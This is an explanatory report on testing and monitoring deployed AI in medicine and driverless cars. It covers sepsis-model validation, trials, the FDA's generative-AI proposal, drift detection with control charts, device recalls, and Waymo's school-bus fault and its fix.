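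The last row matters most for patients who arrive very ill. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

The alert burden also depends on which alerts and sepsis cases people count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, or four to eight to find one who develops it at any time during the rest of the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate.

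The labels remain imperfect too. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases are missing. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, making it look correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

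### Silent runs and supervised use

In *shadow testing*, the model scores live patients but the staff caring for them don't see the results. This can reveal problems with timing. An archive may date a blood result to 9:00, when the nurse drew the sample, but the result reached the computer at 10:30. When a model is tested on the archive, it can therefore seem to give a warning at 9:00 that it could not have given on a real ward. Silent alerts also can't influence treatment, so they can't distort the labels. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals depended on having one switched on.

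A silent run has to last long enough to include a useful number of cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, a run with 1,000 patients includes only 20 cases. If the model catches 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Catching 80 out of 100 cases narrows the range to between 71% and 87%, but a run needs 5,000 patients to include that many cases.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the silent model flags someone in obvious danger. The patient could die if staff ignore the warning, but if they act on it, the test is no longer silent for that patient. One compromise is for a clinician outside the ward to review only the most extreme scores and record every time they step in.

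Supervised use ideally starts on one or two wards, where staff see the alerts but still make the decisions. A common fault at this stage is that nobody acts on the alerts. The alerts may go to a nurse who can't prescribe antibiotics, or staff may dismiss them after a run of false ones. Suppose doctors are already treating nine of the 16 patients with true alerts, and staff dismiss the alerts for three of the other seven. The model still has a sensitivity of 80%, but only four patients get earlier treatment. Staff can also follow bad advice, and their own skills may fade if they use the model for a long time.

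### Randomised trials

If deaths fall after a hospital installs a model, the cause could be new staff or a mild winter. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the model. Researchers sometimes randomise whole wards or clinicians instead, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to watch the others more closely.

Trials that measure deaths have to be very large. Suppose that 10% of sepsis patients die and that alerts would reduce this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the trial would have to enroll about 1.35 million people. Most trials therefore measure an outcome that requires fewer patients, such as time to treatment.

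Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's original sepsis model in a small trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They randomised 598 emergency patients to usual care, either alone or with a sepsis flag and a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. This suggests that even a model that ranks patients poorly can help if its alerts reach someone who will act. But the trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the model may account for only part of the improvement.

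More recent studies have tested AI advice to radiologists, primary care clinicians and the general public.

In 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan. Cancers found between screenings, the primary outcome, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. False alarms were the main harm to watch for, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The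 trial did not show whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the team identified no harm caused by the advice. Clinicians at first left more than a third of the most serious warnings unresolved, but this fell to about a fifth after they began receiving coaching from their clinics. OpenAI, which made the language model, took part in the study. The reviewers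 relied on written notes, so the tool could have improved the notes more than the care.

**Advice to the public.** Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. The main outcomes were whether people named a relevant condition and chose the right level of care, such as calling an ambulance. Because no real patients took part, the study could not measure actual harm.

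| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the model needed. In about two thirds of conversations, the model's replies included a relevant condition, but many people did not include it in their final answer. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may produce better questions, but a better exam score would not show whether they do.

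A model that does well on its own can also give doctors little help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that gives doctors such a tool therefore needs test results for doctors using it.

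### The FDA's competency proposal

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests testing devices that use generative AI roughly as medicine tests doctors, who take exams and then practise under supervision rather than being tested on every possible patient. Such a device can receive so many different inputs that testing a representative sample may be impractical, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

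*Benchmarking* is the equivalent of the exam and involves no patients. Innolitics lists ten areas it could cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Missing a real emergency and sending everyone to the emergency department would both count as failures. The manufacturer would set the pass mark in advance. Graders, including any language model used as one, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The test would cover the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards.

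The second step, *clinical confirmation*, could take five forms, from least to most demanding:

1. testing on real patients' past data
2. shadow testing
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The manufacturer would choose and justify a method in proportion to the risk, so many devices might never go through a trial.

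The comparison with doctors has limits. Exam results are informative about a doctor partly because the doctor has also spent years with patients. A language model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, which is another form of leakage. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do when using the models. Retrospective and shadow testing would not reveal this problem, and clinical confirmation could reveal it only if it included real users.

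Lenz points out that the two steps are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also criticises the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should write requirements for a device whose answers vary, since the pass marks depend on those requirements.

The paper is not even draft guidance, and the FDA says it is not meant to set out what evidence manufacturers must submit. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The agency's digital health director has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but Covington warns that this could take months or years. Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA has the power to adopt the paper's approach. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says it would almost certainly require new legislation, while Lenz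 thinks the proposals for pre-release testing fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers.

### More uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost more than a small company can afford. It says monitoring would cover later versions and patients the study's designers didn't think to include. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association similarly says that some risks may emerge only after deployment.

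The obvious objection is that patients would bear the extra risk, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose a device has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. If monitoring takes three months to detect the fault, about 300 people will have received that advice. A study of 1,000 patients before release would probably have missed the fault, which partly supports Innolitics. But if the device gave dangerous advice in one of every 100 conversations, the study would almost certainly have caught it, while three months of use would expose 30,000 people.

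Trading some testing before release for monitoring afterwards makes sense only if the monitoring is done and works. In an earlier consultation, industry groups opposed universal requirements to monitor AI devices after release, according to MedTech Dive. Lenz reports that the FDA's guidance has allowed for this kind of trade but that the agency has been reluctant to use it. Even with a well-run programme, it may be hard to establish whether the advice helped, because patients who use the device may differ from those who don't, and a randomised trial is harder to start once everyone has it.

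The case for the trade is strongest when errors are minor, quickly visible and easy to reverse, as with a tool that drafts a note for a doctor to check. It is much weaker for advice on insulin or chest pain, where one wrong answer can kill and the manufacturer may never hear about it. For those uses, the manufacturer could release the device to a few clinics first and expand only after the results for each group of patients meet a safety limit set in advance. Fewer people would be exposed to an undiscovered fault, and if the manufacturer chose at random which clinics got the device first, the clinics still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

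## Watching performance after release

A medical model that passed every test before release can get worse without anyone changing it, because the patients, staff and laboratory equipment around it change. To detect a slow rise in the share of patients the model misses, people have to collect results over weeks or months and compare them with the earlier test results. Monitors that check a car or a pump from second to second are not designed to detect such a slow change.

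### What to track

For a sepsis model, a hospital can track at least six things, and each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of patients with no blood count | A broken data feed or a new kind of patient, within hours | Inputs can change without making the model less accurate |
| Outputs, such as alerts per day | A sudden change in the model's behaviour | A real outbreak also causes more alerts |
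| Confirmed outcomes | Whether the model was right | They arrive late, and treatment can change them |
| Staff overrides | Alerts that clinicians think are wrong | Tired staff dismiss correct alerts, and trusting staff accept wrong ones |
| Near misses | Hazards that have not yet hurt anyone | A rise may only mean that staff report more |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Patients rarely know that an alert was missing |

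Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis algorithm raised more alerts, which probably disrupted care, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. An alert count alone can't show whether more patients have sepsis or the model is misclassifying another illness as sepsis.

Override rates are just as ambiguous. If doctors dismissed 40% of alerts last year and 10% this year, either the alerts have improved or the doctors have stopped checking them. A senior clinician could find out which by reviewing a random sample of the alerts that doctors accepted.

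### Drift in the patients and drift in the disease

*Drift* is a change over time that makes a model less accurate. The change can be in the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives a hospital example of each. One model predicted which emergency patients would need admission, partly from their breathing rate and how they arrived. COVID-19 changed both inputs, and the model's performance fell. The pandemic may also have changed how the inputs relate to admission. The other example is a model that predicts low blood pressure. If the hospital adopts new treatment guidelines, a patient's past medication no longer predicts their blood pressure in the same way, even if the patients are no different.

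Both kinds of drift can cause the same fall in overall performance, as these invented figures for 200 sepsis cases show:

| | Cases under 65 | Share missed | Cases 65 and over | Share missed | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 125 | 2% | 75 | 10% | 5% |
| More older patients | 50 | 2% | 150 | 10% | 8% |
| Changed relation | 125 | 5% | 75 | 13% | 8% |

In the second row, the model works as well as before on each age group, but the hospital has more patients of the kind it handles badly. In the third row, the model has become worse for everyone. Splitting the results by age distinguishes the two cases in this example, but real patients differ in many ways at once. Surgical units have a similar problem when they compare results over time, and *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes charts that allow for each patient's condition before the operation. Feng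 and colleagues describe methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data. These methods respond only to changes in the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes.

Those methods need confirmed outcomes, whereas a hospital can chart a model's inputs straight away. But if the model has hundreds of inputs, charting them may produce too many false alarms or too few real ones. Some changes can be detected without statistics. Feng and colleagues suggest that the monitoring team join hospital mailing lists to hear about new policies before they affect the model.

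### A control chart

A *control chart* plots a measure over time and marks the limits of its ordinary variation. For example, a group of hospitals that confirms 200 sepsis cases a week could plot the percentage its model misses, which is normally 5%.

1. The expected number of misses is 200 × 0.05 = 10 a week.
2. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1.
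3. A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the average, at about 19.2, so the alarm sounds at 20 misses.

If the miss rate stays at 5%, the chart gives a false alarm about once in seven years. If the rate rises to 8%, the model misses 16 cases in an average week, which is still below the limit. The alarm sounds in roughly 18% of weeks, so detection takes five to six weeks on average. By then the model has missed about 34 more patients than it would have at the old rate. About one time in nine, detection takes 12 weeks or longer.

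The chart is slow because it treats each week separately. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, combines evidence from successive weeks. Each week the analyst adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts 13, which is between the 10 expected at the old rate and the 16 expected at the new one. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, and a total of 9 triggers an alarm. Three weeks with 16 misses each would take the total to 3, 6 and then 9, although no single week reached 20. On average, this chart detects the rise to 8% in about 3.6 weeks and gives a false alarm once every nine or ten years. The CUSUM has less of an advantage when the change is large. If the miss rate jumped to 15%, the simple chart would almost certainly detect it in the first week.

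Lowering the simple chart's limit also speeds up detection. With an alarm at 16 misses, detection takes under two weeks, but a false alarm comes about every 23 weeks. A team with 20 such charts would have nearly one false alarm a week. Each one takes up analysts' time, and people who keep finding nothing wrong start to dismiss the alarms. The team might also suspend a model that works, and its patients would lose the warnings.

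A single hospital may confirm only 20 sepsis cases a week. If it waited for 200 cases before each check, the simple chart would take over a year to detect the same rise. Hospitals can pool their results, though a pooled average may hide a fault at one site. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme supports monitoring in real use, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*.

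### Outcomes that arrive late

The chart depends on the hospital knowing each week which patients had sepsis. Other outcomes, such as death or a second cancer, can take months or years to occur. A cancer that breast-screening software missed may go undetected until the next screening round.

One remedy is to use an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as an unplanned return to hospital within a week. This works only while the substitute still predicts the real outcome, which the hospital has to check when the late results come in. Another is to have experts review a random sample now. For example, two radiologists could reread some of the scans that the software scored as low-risk. Charts of the software's inputs and outputs can also give some warning.

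Analysts also have to give every patient the same follow-up time. Suppose a model predicts death within 90 days. Nearly all the patients it scored last week are still alive, so if analysts count them as survivors, the model will seem to overestimate the risk. They should count only patients whose 90 days are over.

### Warnings that prevent the predicted event

A useful warning leads to treatment, which may prevent the event that would have shown the warning to be right. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and fails to flag 10 others who deteriorate.

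| Effect of the alerts | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Alerts that look right | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on them | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| Treatment prevents 20 events | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Treatment prevents 30 events | 10 | 10% | 50% |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, but its measured performance is lowest where it helps most. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain the model or switch it off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low.

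The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. But if the model catches 95% of cases, a test with 200 cases would leave about 190 patients without a warning the model could have given. Withholding those warnings is hard to justify once doctors rely on the model.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events were prevented and adding them to the number that occurred. If the alerts in the example led doctors to treat 50 extra patients, and treatment prevents the event in 40% of them, it prevented 20 events. Adding these to the 20 that occurred gives the 40 that would have happened without the alerts. But if the hospital wrongly assumed that treatment prevents the event in only 20% of them, it would add back 10 and calculate a sensitivity of 75% instead of 80%.

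The method recovered the right answers in simulation, but Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully test its main assumption, which is that the estimate of the treatment's effect accounts for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. It also handles only one prediction per patient or visit, so it would not suit Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient repeatedly.

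### How many hospitals check

University of Minnesota researchers analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey and found that about 65% used predictive models. 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are self-reported, and they may include hospitals that checked a model once at installation but did not monitor it continuously.

The interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that continuous monitoring was rarer. Most of the institutions used ad hoc methods. One medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital then settled on yearly checks. On that schedule, a fault that starts at a random time lasts six months on average before the next check. In the control chart example, about 156 more patients would be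 missed in that time.

*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that most studies of deployed sepsis models did not report how accurate the models were in use. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Three studies are too few to estimate how often sepsis models deteriorate, but they show that some do.

A hospital may also be unable to tell when a product has changed. If a symptom-advice app runs on another firm's language model, the app's answers can change when the supplier updates that model, even though the app's maker has released nothing. The National Law Review advises manufacturers to use their contracts to require timely notice of changes, and to define what triggers a reassessment. The manufacturer can also ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, and can send the model the same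 test questions every day to detect unannounced changes. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the same problem. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and draft guidance on generative AI.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls show which faults became serious enough for a manufacturer to act. A recall can be a software correction and need not remove the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double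 the share for all devices that took the same regulatory route. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts devices instead of recalls and reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903. The median time to recall was 15 months. The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected, which is a reason to monitor users as well as the model.

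Both studies link recalls to weak clinical evidence. In the 2026 study, 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study had a recall, against 7.8% of those without one. After adjustment for other differences, devices with no information about such a study had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the link was less certain, with a plausible range from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. A recall can also mean that a company was watching carefully, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may have had less scrutiny.

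Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of device reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a hospital that relied on these sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

### The sinus-surgery navigation reports

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In the roughly three years before, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events.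 These describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. This rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that operations became more dangerous. If surgeons used the system nine times as often, reports would rise this much even if the risk per operation stayed the same. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often events happen, whether the rate has changed, or how two devices compare. People don't report every event, nobody records how often each device is used,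 and Reuters notes that several reports can describe one incident.

Even if the risk did rise, the AI may not be the cause. According to Reuters, TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and plot a path between two points, while most of the alleged errors concerned the location of the instruments. An ordinary tracking fault could cause such errors. Acclarent recalled TruDi software in September 2023 because the screen could show the tip of one instrument in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention AI. The recall supports the concern about software changes, but it doesn't show whether the learned component contributed to any injury.

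Investigators would need to know how many operations used each version of the software, and they would need the system's logs and the patients' scans. They could then replay the same recorded operations through the old and new versions and compare the displayed positions with the real ones.

A single detailed report can still be valuable, because it can reveal a failure that no test included. Totals for AI devices as a group are less useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 943 reports to such devices between 2010 and 2023, and the vast majority concerned just two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose.

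### Comparison with driverless cars

US manufacturers must report certain device malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries to which they learn a device may have contributed. Hospitals have a similar duty for deaths and serious injuries. These duties depend on somebody suspecting the device. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, staff may not suspect the model, because the death looks like any other death from sepsis.

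A crash is much harder to overlook. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the cars record what their sensors detected and what the software did. Companies also know how far their fleets have driven, but only Waymo publishes that distance. The federal crash reports therefore have the same gap as the medical ones, but a regulator could easily close it by requiring companies to report mileage.

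Crash reports also leave out dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as a car passing a school bus while children are boarding. A fleet operator can search its recordings for these events, but a car that failed to detect a lane closure won't have logged entering the closed lane. The search needs an independent source, such as road agencies' records of closures or people who review a random sample of drives. A bad manoeuvre can also look harmless because another driver swerved in time, which is similar to the prevented sepsis case.

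### Setting the thresholds in advance

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals linked it to corrective steps and made clear who was responsible. The possible steps range from review and retraining to restriction or withdrawal, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*. These thresholds are invented:

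| Step | Sepsis model | Driverless taxis and closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cumulative total reaches 9, or the outcome data stop arriving | Any entry into a closed lane |
| Restrict | 15% of cases missed over four weeks: use the model only on wards where it still works | Two entries in one week: leave the freeways |
| Shut down | 30% of cases missed, or scores attached to the wrong patients | A worker hit, or entries that continue on other roads: stop the fleet |

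The threshold for switching off the model should depend on how well the fallback performs. If nurses scoring patients by hand would miss 30% of the 200 cases each week, or 60, and the model misses 8%, or 16, switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on during the investigation. The hospital should measure the nurses' performance in a drill, because their skills may have faded. If scores are attached to the wrong patients, the hospital should switch the model off immediately, because none of the output is reliable.

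The taxi company can act on less evidence because its passengers can usually travel another way. Suppose its fleet meets 400 closed lanes a week and stays within the earlier limit of entering one in every 10,000. It would then enter two in the same week by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks.

The plan should also name the person who can order each step, a deputy for nights and weekends, and a deadline for the decision. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo might have suspended its service sooner if it had agreed beforehand on a limit for the queue of requests. Without such a limit, staff have to choose one while the service is losing money and the evidence is incomplete, and they may be tempted to wait for another week of data. For the same reason, nobody should be able to raise a limit while its alarm is under investigation.

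## Finding faults and checking that the fix works

When monitoring shows that cars are entering closed lanes or that a sepsis model is missing more patients, engineers have to find the cause, repair it and show that the repair worked. This is harder with a learned component than with ordinary code, because no single line contains the fault and retraining can change the answer to any input. The work usually has seven steps:

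1. Restrict use, so that the fault does less harm in the meantime.
2. Reproduce the failure.
3. Locate its cause in the data, the model, the interaction between parts or the requirement.
4. Repair it.
5. Rerun all earlier tests, including those that seem unrelated.
6. Release the new version in stages.
7. Measure whether the failure comes back.

### Restricting use and reproducing the failure

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by barring its cars from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. A company can impose a restriction like this quickly because it doesn't have to understand the fault first,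 but the restriction may be too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

To reproduce a failure, engineers need the exact inputs, the software version, the map and the settings. For a sepsis model, they need the patient's record as it stood when the model computed its score. If the laboratory has since corrected a blood result, rerunning the model on the current record may give a different score and hide the fault.

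Some failures appear only in certain replays, because the timing between parts of the software varies. If a failure appears in one replay out of five, ten clean replays after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired software would also run cleanly ten times in a row about 11% of the time. It takes 14 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%.

### Locating the cause

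Once engineers can reproduce a failure, they can change one part at a time to find the cause. Suppose a car enters a closed lane in simulation. If it still does so when the planner receives the true positions of the cones, the planner is at fault. If it stays out, the fault is probably in perception, and engineers can then check whether the training data included cones in that arrangement.

Engineers can rarely tell from one failure why a learned component goes wrong, so they look for groups of cases that fail unusually often. They can start by grouping cases by recorded details such as the time of day, the weather or the patient's age. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain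 and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

Often nobody has recorded the detail that the failures share. Engineers can then group the failures by the network's internal values, which tend to be similar for inputs that the network treats alike, and look for what each group has in common. They also have to confirm any suspicious group on new cases, because an analyst who compares 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold will find about five that look worse by chance.

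The next step is to trace the training data behind the failures. This requires a record of which data and labels went into each version of the model. Engineers can pull up the training examples most similar to a failing case and check their labels. If similar sepsis patients all have labels dated to the antibiotic order, the labels are the likely cause. Koh and Liang proposed a way to estimate how a prediction would change if a given example had been missing from training (*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, 2017). The estimate can be unreliable for deep networks, so it is best used to choose which examples to inspect. A more reliable test is to correct or remove the suspect examples, retrain, and see whether the failure disappears, though retraining a large model may take weeks.

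### The school-bus fault

Waymo's school-bus fault came from the interaction between an older feature, which kept cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses, and a change in how the car predicted what other road users would do. The change was part of the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes made the software classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off too early.

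If that account is right, replaying one of these encounters with each combination of parts should give these results:

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Without the priority-vehicle feature | Car waits | Car waits |
| With the priority-vehicle feature | Car waits | Car moves off |

Testing each part separately could have found nothing wrong. The requirements were also at fault, because they did not give staying stopped for a school bus priority over making way for one. Waymo's fix corrected that priority.

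Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee approved a *hotfix*, an update outside the normal release schedule, which reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car received it 56 days after the first known case. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported that October. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

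Waymo could perhaps have reduced the risk sooner by returning to the previous release, but would have lost any other improvements in the new one. It could also have kept cars off the road when school buses were running. The Austin school district's police chief said Waymo had refused repeated requests to stop operating until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

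### Violations after the hotfix

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The NTSB is investigating further cases from 12 and 14 January 2026. In the first, a remote agent had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, so the update may have worked as designed but made no difference.

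Other causes may also have existed before the August release. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The change in prediction in that release cannot explain any earlier cases.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency wrote that most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, and that it would look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

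That majority is weak evidence against the update, because the fleet drove far more miles after it than before. The fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September 2025 and the end of the rollout. At four million miles a week, it would have driven about 200 million between the end of the rollout and the query, or 11 times as many. Even if the update had prevented 80% of incidents, there would still have been about twice as many after it as before. School holidays make the real ratio somewhat smaller. The update may have helped a great deal, but it did not solve the problem.

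Waymo's point about citations is stronger evidence. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks. At that rate, there would have been over 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. There were none, so the rate has probably fallen by at least 90%, as long as police and bus cameras monitored the cars as closely as before. But this is weak evidence about the November 2025 hotfix, since violations continued for months after it and later changes probably caused much of the drop.

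### Why retraining breaks correct answers

Suppose a simple detector reports a closed lane when it counts at least five cones. It misses a closure marked with three, so its developers lower the threshold to three. It now detects that closure, but it also makes the car brake when a road crew has left three cones on the shoulder, which it didn't do before.

Retraining a neural network to correct one answer can change others, because the network uses the same fitted numbers for many different inputs. Some answers near a decision boundary may change even if engineers retrain on identical data, because training usually starts from random numbers.

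Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, which they call *negative flips*. The *negative-flip rate* is the number of these cases divided by the number of all test cases. As an invented example, suppose that two versions of a sepsis model classify the same 10,000 patients:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
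|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The old version is right for 9,500 patients and the new one for 9,600, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. But the new version is wrong for 150 patients whom the old version got right, a negative-flip rate of 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%. A report that gave only the accuracy would leave out these 150 errors.

It also matters which patients these are. A hospital might accept the update if the 150 are scattered among borderline cases, but if 60 of them are on dialysis, the update has created a cluster of failures in one group of patients. Negative flips can also mislead staff who have learned when to trust the model. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) found that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the AI and its user perform worse together, because the AI now makes errors where the user has learned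 to rely on it.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one on cases the old one got right, though this may limit how much the new one improves. They can also leave the network unchanged and put a rule in ordinary code around it. This preserves the network's other answers, but the rule can interact badly with other parts of the system, as the priority-vehicle feature did.

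To find negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, a team has to run both versions on every earlier test and compare the results case by case. These tests become less informative if developers keep adding failed cases to the training data, since a network can learn those cases without learning to handle similar ones. Keeping some failures out of training gives a fairer check of the repair.

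### What a staged release can catch

In a *staged release*, a company gives an update to a small part of its fleet and checks the results before extending it to more cars. Engineers can compare updated cars with cars that haven't been updated in the same city and week, so that weather and traffic affect both groups equally. They should decide in advance what would make them stop the release, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

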